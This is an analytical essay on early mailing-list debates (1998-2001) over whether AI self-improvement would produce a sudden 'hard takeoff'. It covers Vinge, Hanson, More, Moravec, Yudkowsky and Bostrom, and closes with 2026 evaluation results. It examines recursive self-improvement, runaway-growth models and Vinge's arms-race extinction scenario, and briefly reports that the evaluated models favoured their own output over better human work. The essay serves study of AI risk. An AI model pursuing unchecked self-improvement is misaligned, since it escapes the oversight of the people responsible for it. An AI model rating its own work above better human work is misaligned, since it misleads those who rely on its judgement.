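# Early Criticism of Hard Takeoff on the Extropians and SL4 Mailing Lists, 1998 to 2001

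## What did people mean by a hard takeoff in 1998, and who was arguing about it?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to vastly beyond it within hours to months. A soft takeoff would take years, decades or longer. This would give people time to watch the machines improve, correct mistakes and adapt their institutions, whereas in a hard takeoff they would have to get nearly everything right beforehand.

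In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a public discussion of the Singularity, a related but broader idea, and much of it turned into an argument about speed. Hanson doubted that the change would be sudden. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a programmer who had written a long essay on how to build a superhuman AI, was sure it would be. They argued by email on the Extropians list, which belonged to the Extropy Institute, a meeting place for people who wanted and expected radical technological change, such as life extension, molecular manufacturing and thinking machines. The tone was that of a club with a creed, and in *Extropian Principles 3.0* the institute's president, Max More, asked members to review a draft of their "shared values and attitudes". Part of the argument moved to SL4, the list for discussing the Singularity that Yudkowsky started in 2000.

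### Good, Vinge and the vocabulary

The reasoning behind the hard takeoff is older than the phrase. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in 1965, in a passage that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes at length. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the twentieth century ended.

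Good described a series of better and better machines but gave no timetable. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. More important for the later quarrel, Vinge held that a greater intelligence would make progress faster, and that this progress would include making still greater intelligences "on a still-shorter time scale". The explosion depends on this shortening. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole endless series fits into two years. If every redesign takes a year, which Good's premises also allow, there is steady improvement but no explosion.

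Vinge argued by analogy that the intervals would shrink. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which works through trial and error in the real world. People can run simulations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought computers that ran such simulations much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. He could compare the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event only to the rise of humankind. He called the event the Singularity because the old models stop working there. Several readers took the word to mean that something becomes infinite, but in a 1998 reply to his critics, Vinge said he had never claimed that.

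Some other terms recur throughout the debate. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the very abilities that it uses to improve itself. Announcing *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* many years later, Yudkowsky restated Good's thesis as a machine building a smarter version of itself, which builds a smarter one still, until the result is far above human intelligence. A seed AI, in Yudkowsky's usage, is a program built to understand and rewrite its own design. He wrote in 1998 that an acorn is not a tree, and on his view a seed AI could start the runaway while still well below the human level. Weak superhumanity is Vinge's name for a mind of human quality that runs much faster than a human one. He contrasted it with strong superhumanity, a mind better in kind, and argued that a dog's mind run fast enough to live a thousand years in a short time might still never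 reach a human insight.

In 1998 there was no agreed timescale for a hard takeoff. Vinge wrote of hard and soft takeoffs without giving a numerical cutoff between them, though Hanson quoted him as saying a soft takeoff would take about a century. Max More, who criticised the fast view, described it as everything changing within hours, days or at most a few weeks. In a post of 7 September 1998, Hanson read Vinge as predicting a transformation within a few years. Yudkowsky wrote in one place that the decisive stage could take a fraction of a second and in another that it would take between an hour and a year. Dan Clemmensen, answering a puzzled list member in July 1998, was willing to count a change of trends within twenty years or so as relatively sudden.

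Hanson and Yudkowsky also meant different things by "fast". Hanson spoke of explosive growth, meaning a sudden, very rapid rise in world economic output. Yudkowsky answered in a post of 17 September 1998 that he neither knew nor cared about that, and that he was predicting a superintelligence with a billion times the raw power of a human mind. Either could happen without the other, at least for a while. A laboratory might have a vastly superhuman machine for some months before any growth figure moved, and Hanson could then say that nothing explosive had happened while Yudkowsky said that it was already over. Some of their misunderstandings over the following two weeks came from this difference.

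Philosophers still argue over a claim close to Yudkowsky's. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) disputes the view that AI agents able to improve themselves will soon surpass ordinary human intelligence many times over. Thorstad objects that defenders of this view have not supported their assumptions about growth, and Hanson made much the same objection in 1998.

### The symposium

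Hanson was motivated by impatience with earlier discussions of the Singularity. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he observed that there had been thousands of these conversations, but that they ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one claim properly. He was not sceptical of fast growth itself. In June 1998 he had published a paper on what explosive economic growth would require. In the abstract, which Nick Bostrom posted to the list on 14 June, he estimated from historical trends that a switch to a much faster mode of growth was roughly a century and a half away. A new technology might bring the switch forward, but only if it improved almost every form of capital and investment.

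To keep the conversations from wandering, Hanson had everyone discuss Vinge's version of the idea. He asked 34 people for comments on Vinge's writings, of up to 1,500 words each, as he explained to the list on 17 August 1998. Thirteen people sent comments, and Vinge replied to all of them. An open discussion followed on the Extropians list. It began on 6 September and ended on the night of Saturday the 19th, according to Hanson's closing message, though his web page gives the 20th.

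Hanson had invited comments from Good, the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, the physicist Freeman Dyson, and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, but none of them sent any. The thirteen people who did comment were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Robin Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Benford, Brin and Broderick wrote science fiction, Nielsen worked on quantum computing, Bostrom was a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and several of the rest were regulars on the list. Hanson was the only economist among them, so the economic case against a sudden change came largely from him.

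Eight of the thirteen commented on speed, some only in passing. Yudkowsky expected the fastest change. Bostrom thought that superintelligence and nanotechnology (the manufacture of things by molecular machines) would each soon lead to the other, and that a superintelligence might change important features of the world very quickly even without nanotechnology. Max More doubted both that superhuman AI would follow at once from human-level AI and that the world would change within weeks if it did. Hanson argued that a mind finds further improvements harder once it has used up the easy ones. Chislenko's objection was about design. He argued that giving a program with the intelligence of a small insect a million times the memory and speed would produce a lot of very fast insects. McCluskey disliked the word "singularity" because it encouraged people to replace an S-shaped curve with a vertical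 step. Benford held that some "resistive term", such as a glitch or a power failure, always turns up and stops a runaway process. Sandberg asked whether new technology would spread quickly enough to stop one group from pulling far ahead of everybody else.

The other main topic was Vinge's claim that life after the Singularity is as unknowable to us as human life is to a goldfish. Hanson also attacked this claim, arguing that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can. Bostrom thought that one could predict a good deal from the values a superintelligence's makers gave it. Nielsen pointed to limits from physics and computer science that would apply to any machine, however intelligent, and Sullivan believed that a patient and broad-minded human could eventually follow whatever a superhuman mind had worked out. Broderick was closer to Vinge.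 He treated the Singularity as a barrier to confident forecasting, though he repeated Sandberg's warning that calling things unpredictable tends to end inquiry. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake even to ask how the Singularity would alter our world, since hardly any of that world would be left.

Brin and Porter belong to neither group. Brin set the idea in a long history of hopes for transcendence. Porter wanted to lay out every scenario on a grid of assumptions, and suggested modeling how hard it is to increase intelligence, given the resources of whoever is trying. The debate about speed needed such a model most, but he did not build one.

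Vinge noticed that the commentators mostly accepted that someone could build a machine equal to a human mind, which people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted. They objected instead to the word "unknowable". He settled for the milder claim that progress would become qualitatively less understandable than in the past, and Hanson said on 7 September that he found it hard to object much to the new wording. Hanson thought the real difference was about timing. Most thoughtful people, he said, would accept that superhuman minds might arise and remake the world over the next billion years, but Vinge expected the minds within decades and the remaking done a few years after they arrived.

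### Where Moravec stood

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was among the best-known believers in human-level machines, and his name came up on both sides. He sent no comment, and he does not appear to have written in the September discussion. When Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend explosive growth, Yudkowsky replied on 17 September that there were many others elsewhere, and named Moravec and Drexler as examples of "Strong Singularitarians". Vinge, in his reply to Nielsen, had put Moravec on the other side, as the author of a soft-takeoff scenario in which old-style humans keep the Earth while hard competition rules everywhere else.

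Moravec had explained his own view to Hanson a few months before. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The *Journal of Transhumanism* published the paper with an exchange of letters, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, in which Hanson (1998) asked why, if hardware sets the pace, the field should not dismiss most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

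Moravec answered with a small model. It assumed that a standard computer runs at 100 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), that human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with standard machines then get human-level AI in year 20. If half of them are dismissed and the others get twice the computing power, the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125 researchers it is ready in year 17, and with ten in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in fourteen years. He thought of AI as retracing the evolution of the brain in many small steps, each useful in itself, and hoped that a robot industry would pay for them.

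This is a gradual path to human-level AI, and it leaves open what happens after that. One reader, David Villa, raised that point with Moravec on 19 April 1998. Villa wrote that if twenty million dollars would bring a machine close to human intelligence, thirty or forty million might take it beyond, and the process would "bootstrap" itself to cheap and very powerful minds. Moravec neither accepted nor disputed the bootstrap claim and replied only about money. He said that the machine would cost at least hundreds of millions and that nobody in power saw the need. Since computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with spending, he was happy to keep working patiently towards AI around 2020.

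In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of its computers. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor, so that V = e^W. If people alone add knowledge at a steady rate, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers instead produce the knowledge, in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = e^W and V = −1/t. Speed rises slowly for a long time, looks like an ordinary exponential around t = −1, and becomes infinite at t = 0. It still becomes infinite if people go on contributing alongside the machines.

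Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because a lot of new knowledge replaces old knowledge, whereas the model assumes it multiplies the effect. He then tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge (V = W), knowledge grows exponentially and there is no singularity. If speed is proportional to the square of knowledge, the singularity returns, which surprised him. He could not work out the cases in between until *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) replaced the first set of equations. If knowledge grows at a rate equal to its own amount raised to any power above one, it reaches infinity in a finite time. This happens at t = 1 for a power of 2, at t = 10 for a power of 1.1, and later still as the power approaches one.

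The result therefore depends on an exponent that nobody had measured, and on whether t is measured in months or centuries. Members of the Extropians list raised other objections. Hal Finney argued in November 1999 that diminishing returns, and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people, would keep knowledge from growing in proportion to computing power. Hanson thought the worse problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

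Yudkowsky and Vinge were each partly right about Moravec. He took the mathematics of a runaway seriously, but he described progress to human-level machines as slow, commercial and incremental. Yudkowsky could count him as an ally on speed only if Moravec expected a leap from human to vastly superhuman ability in months, and nothing Moravec wrote in the 1998 exchange commits him to that. His dates were for the arrival of human-level machines and don't show how fast he expected progress to be afterwards. In a post of 19 November 1999, Finney was amused to find that Moravec now said 2040.

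### Vinge's bet and Hanson's complaint

When pressed, Vinge opened his reply by reducing his position to two points. He said that superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would lead to forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. Neither point concerns speed, but in the same reply he told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast", and referred him to an answer to Bostrom that repeated the 1993 analogy with natural selection.

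Vinge gave his fullest account of the alternatives on 16 September, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list. He described three possible futures: no Singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. He thought the outcome depended on the technology, with AI carrying a high possibility of a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification, the improvement of human minds by linking them closely with computers, might be slow to develop and then explosive. Metaman, humanity and its machines as one large organism, would probably have a very gentle takeoff. Uploads, human minds copied into computers, would give only weak superhumanity in their most conservative form.

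Vinge then ranked the scenarios, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, meaning large numbers of small linked processors. He put the opposite extreme second, with no Singularity at all because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. He gave no probabilities, and with at least four candidates, he may have put even the favourite well below 50 percent.

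Vinge had sketched an argument for the runner-up in his reply to More, under the name "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". If the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, then hardware that doubles every two years would add only the same fixed amount to software every two years. Vinge offered this only as what analysts in 2050 might say had been obvious all along. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if engineers went on specifying large systems step by step, and on the Singularity if the most powerful systems came to need biological methods and behaved somewhat unpredictably, like animals. Neural networks, which get their abilities from training rather than a written specification, fit the latter description fairly well.

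Vinge ranked the hard takeoff first but hoped for a soft one, which he told More would be "ever so much safer". The case that frightened him most was a hard takeoff in the middle of an arms race. He pictured two states with military programmes, each convinced that final victory would go to whoever reached superintelligence first, and each spying on the other with better and better tools, until only a few hours of the race were left and both took very large risks. Vinge wrote that this might be a real extinction event.

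This was not what Hanson wanted from Vinge. When Hanson opened the discussion on 7 September, he asked everyone to state their claims clearly and bring evidence, and the same day he pointed out that Vinge's answer on speed only rephrased a paragraph from 1993. On 16 September, about half an hour after forwarding the message with the ranking, he gave up in a post that began "O.K. Uncle." He wrote that he had assumed Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to go with it, but the concept seemed to be only that there would be big changes once there are superhumans. It did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions on how soon and how fast, and Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them". Hanson said much the same of Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but kept his views on its speed for private conversation.

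The complaint is a little hard on Vinge personally, since he had warned beforehand, as Hanson told the list on 2 September, that his teaching might make him slow or brief. But Hanson was right on the substance. In 1993 and 1998, Vinge supported his claim about the speed of the transition with an analogy and an intuition, and never said how much faster progress should become for a given gain in intelligence. When he wrote to the list again, on 19 September, he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon".

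So it was left to Yudkowsky to defend a hard takeoff, which he did gladly. On 17 September he hypothesized that an intelligence about five times the human level would pass very quickly to nanotechnology and to billions of times human intelligence. He added that the valid reasons for believing this were accessible only to people with technical knowledge. Hanson asked why, if so many experts agreed, he could find no coherent analysis in print. On 21 September, Peter McCluskey wrote that he doubted more than half a dozen people met Yudkowsky's standard of expertise, and thought it quite possible that none of them had ever heard an informed objection.

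## Would AI at the human level become superhuman at once?

In the symposium, Max More doubted that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and Yudkowsky had singled this out as a good objection. More also questioned how fast the world would then change, but that depends more on economics and institutions than on minds.

Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that superhuman AI would soon follow. He knew that this reversed the usual doubt. Vinge's earlier audiences had doubted human-level AI, but accepted that if it came, superhuman AI would follow soon after.

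### More's objection

More observed that people already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. He saw no reason why a machine of the same ability should do better. He granted that engineers could easily produce weak superhumanity by speeding the machine up. But a fast human mind would still have limited imagination and trouble with long chains of reasoning, just as the dog's mind in Vinge's example still cannot play chess when it is sped up. People can also make up for slow thinking by dividing a research problem among a community. More concluded that faster thinking would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence.

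A fast mind would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. If a research project spends nine tenths of its time on thought and one tenth on experiments, even a mind that thinks infinitely fast could finish it at most ten times faster than people would. If experiments take half the time, the limit is a factor of two. In AI research most experiments are computer programs, so the wait depends on how much computing power the researcher has.

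More accepted that a superintelligence, once it existed, should find it easier to build a still greater one. He questioned only whether the first jump would be easy and immediate, and thought that enormous improvements might take "years or decades or even centuries rather than weeks or hours". He gave no reason to prefer one end of that range to the other, although anyone preparing for the event would plan quite differently for three years than for three centuries.

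One weakness of More's comparison with cognitive scientists is that they have never been able to rewire part of a brain and see by the next morning whether it works better. An AI could copy itself, change the copy, test it and discard it if the change was bad. So people may have failed to make themselves smarter because they lacked access to their own brains, rather than ideas. AI researchers would have been a better comparison for More to use. By 1998 they had spent more than forty years working with human-level intelligence and complete access to their programs' source code, and they had built nothing close to a human mind. An AI that was only as good as those researchers might have been stuck for just as long.

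The point about communities is only half right. A thousand people can work on separate tasks at once, but they are no faster than one person when each step depends on the one before. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than ours would finish ten years of such work in under four days.

### Fast insects and Murphy's Counterpoint

Chislenko's remark about very fast insects was a criticism of predicting future intelligence from charts of computing power. He reasoned that forty years of better hardware would not produce anything more intelligent without better design methods. These could come from human designers, who were slow, or from automatic evolution, in which a program generates many variants and keeps the ones that do well. He had high hopes for evolution, but thought it would often be too slow or too dangerous, as it would be for developing a nuclear power station's control software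 by trial and error.

Chislenko's argument is sound, but it applies mainly below the human level. Insects cannot design anything, whereas a program with the abilities of a good engineer can, and it would be a source of design methods that Chislenko left out. So he gave a reason to expect that human-level AI would take a long time to reach, but hardly any reason to expect that AI would stay at that level for long. Even below the human level, extra computing power can make a program more capable as well as faster. Yudkowsky's example at the time was the chess computer Deep Thought, which played qualitatively better chess by doing much more of a simple search. Neural networks are a stronger case, because their makers use extra computing power to train a larger and more capable network, while Chislenko imagined the old program running faster.

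Murphy's Counterpoint, under which software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, also bears on whether AI would reach the human level at all. Vinge told More that if nobody ever built a machine equal to a person, this was the most likely technical reason. He imagined a future in which every attempt to build a very large and complex system fails, and the Year 2000 bug (a fault in programs that stored years as two digits) is only the first famous case. He said he had bungled the wording of the rule by not giving a measure of how effective software is, and suggested watching for symptoms instead. A run of painful system failures would be some evidence for the rule, but some failures would happen anyway, and he thought new programming methods would be a better guide.

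More could have used the same rule one stage higher. Suppose we score software by the number of zeros in the speed, in instructions per second, of the fastest computer that can run it. Moravec's figure for human performance, 100 million MIPS, is a one with fourteen zeros, so human-level software scores 14. A computer a hundred times as fast allows a score of 16, only a seventh more. Doubling the score takes a computer a hundred trillion times as fast. If anything like this were true, an AI that reached the human level with plenty of computing power to spare would still improve slowly. But the result depends entirely on the choice of scale, and Vinge had admitted to this gap.

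### Yudkowsky's reply

In response to More's objection, Yudkowsky wrote *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a very long, half-finished design for a seed AI. He announced it on the evening of 7 September and credited More with provoking it. He had tried to list every principle that would affect such an AI's path, and realised that the list needed its own page. An hour after the announcement he added *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses", and then posted extracts from it to the mailing list as *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). He called More's objection the best one raised, because it was a question about AI and cognitive science and could therefore have an answer.

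Yudkowsky began with three quantities. Power is the computing power the AI runs on. Intelligence is what it can do. Efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. Power and efficiency together determine intelligence, which in turn affects efficiency, because a smarter AI is better at optimising its own code. Power stays roughly fixed for months at a time and rises sharply only when the AI itself can advance technology, for example by designing better circuits.

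An AI that improves its own code can create a feedback loop. Suppose one added unit of intelligence lets the AI improve its code enough to gain another k units, which bring k × k more, and so on. If k is close to zero, the AI has hit a bottleneck. If k is 0.5, the original unit grows to 2 in total before the process dies out, and if k is 0.9, it grows to 10. If k is 1 or more, the growth does not stop. Yudkowsky did not write the loop out this way, but it is a fair version of his Transcend Point, which he defined as the point where each increment of intelligence yields enough efficiency to produce an equal or greater increment, or at least one that keeps the reaction going. He placed a Singularity Point beyond that, where a gain in intelligence brings more power as well as more efficiency.

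Hanson mainly questioned whether k stays high once the easy improvements are gone. A simpler problem is that the loop doesn't specify how long each round takes. An AI with k well above one might still need a month for each round if every rewrite took a month to test. Yudkowsky partly conceded this the next day, when he wrote that people might be able to watch the rise in slow motion. So even if a Transcend Point exists, a takeoff in hours or days needs a further argument about the length of each round.

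Yudkowsky argued that an AI at the human level would be past that point, even though cognitive scientists are not, because of what he called the AI Advantage. A program with every human ability would also have a computer's abilities, and the two would reinforce each other. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten him in 1997. When this Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a certain square, he would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. The most important case was programming. People understand shapes easily because they have a visual cortex, but they have nothing similar for code. An AI could have a "codic cortex" that let it perceive code directly, as we perceive objects, and it would then find its own mistakes easily. Yudkowsky concluded that a human-equivalent AI "isn't human equivalent at all", because it would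 already be well above us.

This is the best part of the reply. A machine that equals people at every task, including those hardest for computers, will be far better than people at the tasks that are easy for computers. More had assumed, without much reason, that human-level AI would be like a human researcher, only faster. However, the codic cortex was hypothetical, and Yudkowsky supported it with an analogy to vision.

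Yudkowsky then moved the difficulty to an earlier stage. An AI that does not understand its own architecture can only refine the abilities it already has, while one that does can write new abilities or design a better AI. He thought architecture was probably the Transcend Point, so the AI would stall there, somewhere below the human level, and once past it would become superhuman without stalling again. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that had been unable to program itself for new subjects. One program is thin evidence, and in the essay he called the claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck "just a guess".

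The extracts he sent to the list omit that sentence. They also omit the essay's refrain, in which Yudkowsky says that More could be right, then that he could be wrong, then that he could be right. List members who read only the email therefore saw a more confident argument than those who followed the link. Hanson evidently followed it, because his reply of 8 September quotes the definition of the Transcend Point, which the email also omits.

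In both versions, Yudkowsky made More's case better than More had. He said that all humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence. This could be a coincidence, but it could also reflect a bottleneck that every mind runs into, in which case AIs would naturally stop at the human level too. In the essay, he admitted that his own "Algernon's Law", which held that evolution would already have made any simple change to the brain that was beneficial overall, supported the same conclusion.

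He answered that human intelligence does not build human brains. Genes direct a process that wires up the neurons, which he called the neural programmer, and it works nothing like a human engineer. If anything is stuck, it is the neural programmer, and we can't infer from its limits what a mind that rewrites itself could do. This is a fair answer to the idea of a universal bottleneck, but it only rules out the human case as evidence. We therefore can't use that case to show that self-rewriting minds would easily pass the human level either.

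Yudkowsky also thought that giving more neurons to a particular mental ability was an easy way to enhance human intelligence. He said he found this very probable and had seen evidence for it, but could not formally prove it without further experiments.

Yudkowsky thought the size of the jump depended on how much computing power the first seed AI would need, which he did not know. If its makers were clumsy, a crude version might need a hundred times the power of a human brain. Once the AI had made its code as efficient as the brain's, its old mind would fit into 1 percent of the machine and it could grow into the other 99 percent. If its makers were very good, the AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. It would then have no spare computing power to grow into, and might stay at the human level for years, through two or three doublings of computing power, before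 it surpassed it. "I think ten years is the upper limit", he wrote.

Jeff Davis objected in August 1999 that the first AI's improved descendants would have only the hardware that the first AI needed, so the jump must have a limit. The reply was that a first-stage seed AI would be so inefficient that its hardware should easily support a transhuman one. On this view, a worse first design would lead to a sharper rise in intelligence. The reply was also a guess, and it assumed that the makers would design the first AI badly.

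Yudkowsky did not derive the ten years from anything. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years, but he did not explain why that would be enough for an AI that was stuck. In the same post he allowed that a transhuman AI might need a huge increase in power to improve further, though he thought this unlikely. Ten years was still a large concession, because a decade with human-level machines would give people much of what they hope to get from a soft takeoff, whatever happened afterwards.

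On 8 September, Hanson asked Yudkowsky what he based his conclusions on, if he would not accept analogies with other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he had designed the thing, and this was how he thought it would work and why. He argued that a seed AI would develop in sharp snaps and bottlenecks, because each gain in intelligence either sustains the reaction or does not. He also said that all existing AI programs behaved this way. He guessed that the decisive ability was adding new domains, as Lenat had done with EURISKO, and that this ability depended on understanding architecture, but he said he was of course not certain.

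Even the claim Yudkowsky argued for is too simple. A k of 0.9 multiplies every gain by ten before progress stops, and a k of 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred, so many outcomes are possible between a stall and a runaway. His forecast also went well beyond that claim, predicting a snap that would begin short of the human level, pass it rapidly and halt only when the AI was clever enough to build new technology fast. More's whole objection was that the rise might halt near the human level. Yudkowsky showed that More could be wrong, but had only guesses about where the rise would halt. He later declared everything he had produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

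### Bostrom's way round the objection

On 8 September Bostrom posted an argument that required only the weak superhumanity More had already granted. He supposed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in the first half of the next century as a general assembler, a machine that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. People could use it to upload human minds and build computers to run them. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. On such a machine an upload would live through more than two thousand years in a day. In that time the best human minds would almost certainly design better computers. They would also control a laboratory that worked at molecular speed, so they would not have to wait for people to carry out tests. They could then build larger computers, and machines to fetch more raw materials.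 Bostrom thought all this could happen in less than 24 hours, and concluded that the Singularity would come no later than uploading.

Most of More's objection fails against Bostrom's scenario. More thought better ideas about intelligence were needed, and two thousand years is long enough for the best human minds to have some. There is no wait for experiments that can be done inside the molecular laboratory. These include tests of new circuits, though not trials of new drugs on patients, and circuits are enough to keep Bostrom's loop going. More had also said that a few superfast minds would make little difference to the world. But at Bostrom's speed, one upload does as much thinking in a day as a million people, and a thousand uploads do as much as a billion.

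Bryan Moss raised a stronger objection on 10 September. He guessed that a lone human with unlimited time could not recreate the achievements of a human society, and asked how many uploads it would take. He also suspected that the brain might depend on chaotic or analogue processes that do not speed up like ordinary programs. Bostrom had written of brains in the plural, so he could allow for a society of uploads, but he had not said how large it must be or whether a small group isolated for two thousand years would keep having ideas.

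The conclusion also depends heavily on the order in which the technologies arrive. More had expected physical changes to take time unless "full-blown nanotechnology and robotics" came before the superintelligence. Yudkowsky believed that uploading needed nanotechnology so advanced that somebody would have reduced the Earth to goo long before then. McCluskey disagreed on 15 September, and pointed to Ralph Merkle's sketch of how to upload a brain with virtually no new technology. He said the main thing missing was money. If McCluskey was right, the first uploads might run on ordinary computers, without sugar cubes or a molecular laboratory, and perhaps no faster than the people they came from. More's objection would then fully apply to them.

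Hanson never answered Bostrom during the symposium. He explained on 11 September that Vinge had disavowed the upload scenario and that he wanted to keep to Vinge's ideas. On 16 September, Vinge said he did not think he had dismissed the scenario.

### Human level in 2026

Both More and Yudkowsky wrote about the human level as a point that an AI reaches and then either stays at or passes. By late 2026, AI was far above most people at some kinds of thinking and below a competent employee at others. It had proved famous theorems that had long been open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve long-open problems.

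Over the same months, the research organisation Epoch AI tried to get AI models to do its staff's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch held them to the standard it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 percent on Epoch's scoring scheme.

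In November the organisation tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If the October and November scores are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points in about a month, so the shortfall may not last long.

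Ability is uneven even within technical work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

This undermines the premise of More's question, which was what would happen after AI reached an overall human capacity. A model that met Epoch's standard on every task would already be far better than Epoch's staff at mathematics, so the machine as a whole would be superhuman by the time it gained the last human ability. More was also wrong to expect that machines would share our trouble with long chains of reasoning, which turned out to be one of the things they do best. But he was right that being superhuman in one respect need not make a machine superhuman in others. Models that can prove hard theorems still fall back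 on existing ideas in open-ended research, and More thought a shortage of better ideas would hold a fast mind back.

Yudkowsky's idea of the AI Advantage has held up better. He described a machine that has only part of a human mind but matches people overall because of what computers do well, and current models look a good deal like that. His prediction of a snap has held up less well. He expected one decisive ability, the understanding of program architecture, to raise all the others. Models became very good at writing software, but their other abilities still arrived at different times. His single quantity called intelligence cannot describe a system that gets 98 percent on the hardest mathematics and falls short on an ordinary research task. His ten-year limit has no starting date, because there was no day on which AI reached the human level.

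A sudden rise is still possible later. The arithmetic about experiments also applies here. If AI does nine tenths of the work of AI research at enormous speed and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace, research goes at most ten times as fast as before. AI's uneven abilities impose this limit only until a model can do the remaining tenth too. The pace could then jump by much more than the last small gain in ability would suggest.

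## Do the improvements get harder as the improver gets smarter?

Hanson's main objection to a hard takeoff was that a mind improving itself would use up the easy improvements first. He raised it in his comment for the symposium and was still pressing Yudkowsky on it three weeks later. This objection is more fundamental than More's doubt about the human level because it applies at every level of ability and would hold even if a mind kept getting smarter forever without its progress speeding up.

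### The engineer who becomes 1 percent smarter

Hanson thought that believers in an explosion often pictured a single engineer whose task is to redesign itself to be 1 percent smarter. Each redesign slightly speeds up all its mental work, including the next redesign, so each 1 percent takes slightly less time than the last. Hanson accepted that this engineer's intelligence would become infinite within a finite time if the task stayed equally hard however smart the engineer already was, but he saw no reason to assume that.

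The outcome depends heavily on how quickly the steps get harder. Suppose each step raises ability by 1 percent, the first step takes a month, and "difficulty" means the amount of work a step would take an engineer of fixed ability. If every step is equally difficult, the second takes 1/1.01 of a month, the third takes 1/1.01² of a month, and the endless series adds up to 101 months. If each step is 1 percent more difficult than the one before, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added ability, so every step takes a month and ability doubles about every 70 months. If each step is 2 percent more difficult, the steps slowly get longer and ability rises in roughly a straight line.

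| Rise in difficulty per step | First doubling of ability | Second doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 months | 25 months | Infinite after 101 months |
| 0.5 percent | 59 months | 42 months | Infinite after 202 months |
| 1 percent | 70 months | 70 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 2 percent | 100 months | 198 months | Roughly linear growth |

In every row the engineer improves itself and each improvement helps with the next, so we can't infer a hard takeoff from feedback alone. Early progress is weak evidence too, since the first twelve steps take 11.4 months if difficulty is constant and 12.7 months if it rises by 2 percent a step.

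Hanson supported his doubt with examples of human improvement. Students learn how to learn, so schooling has some of the engineer's feedback. But teachers teach the most valuable ideas first, and further schooling eventually adds less and less to what a person can produce. Factory workers become more productive with practice, but the gains shrink according to a power law. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century (the Flynn effect), but at a steady rate. Hanson added that computers had made engineers much more capable without shortening the doubling time of hardware.

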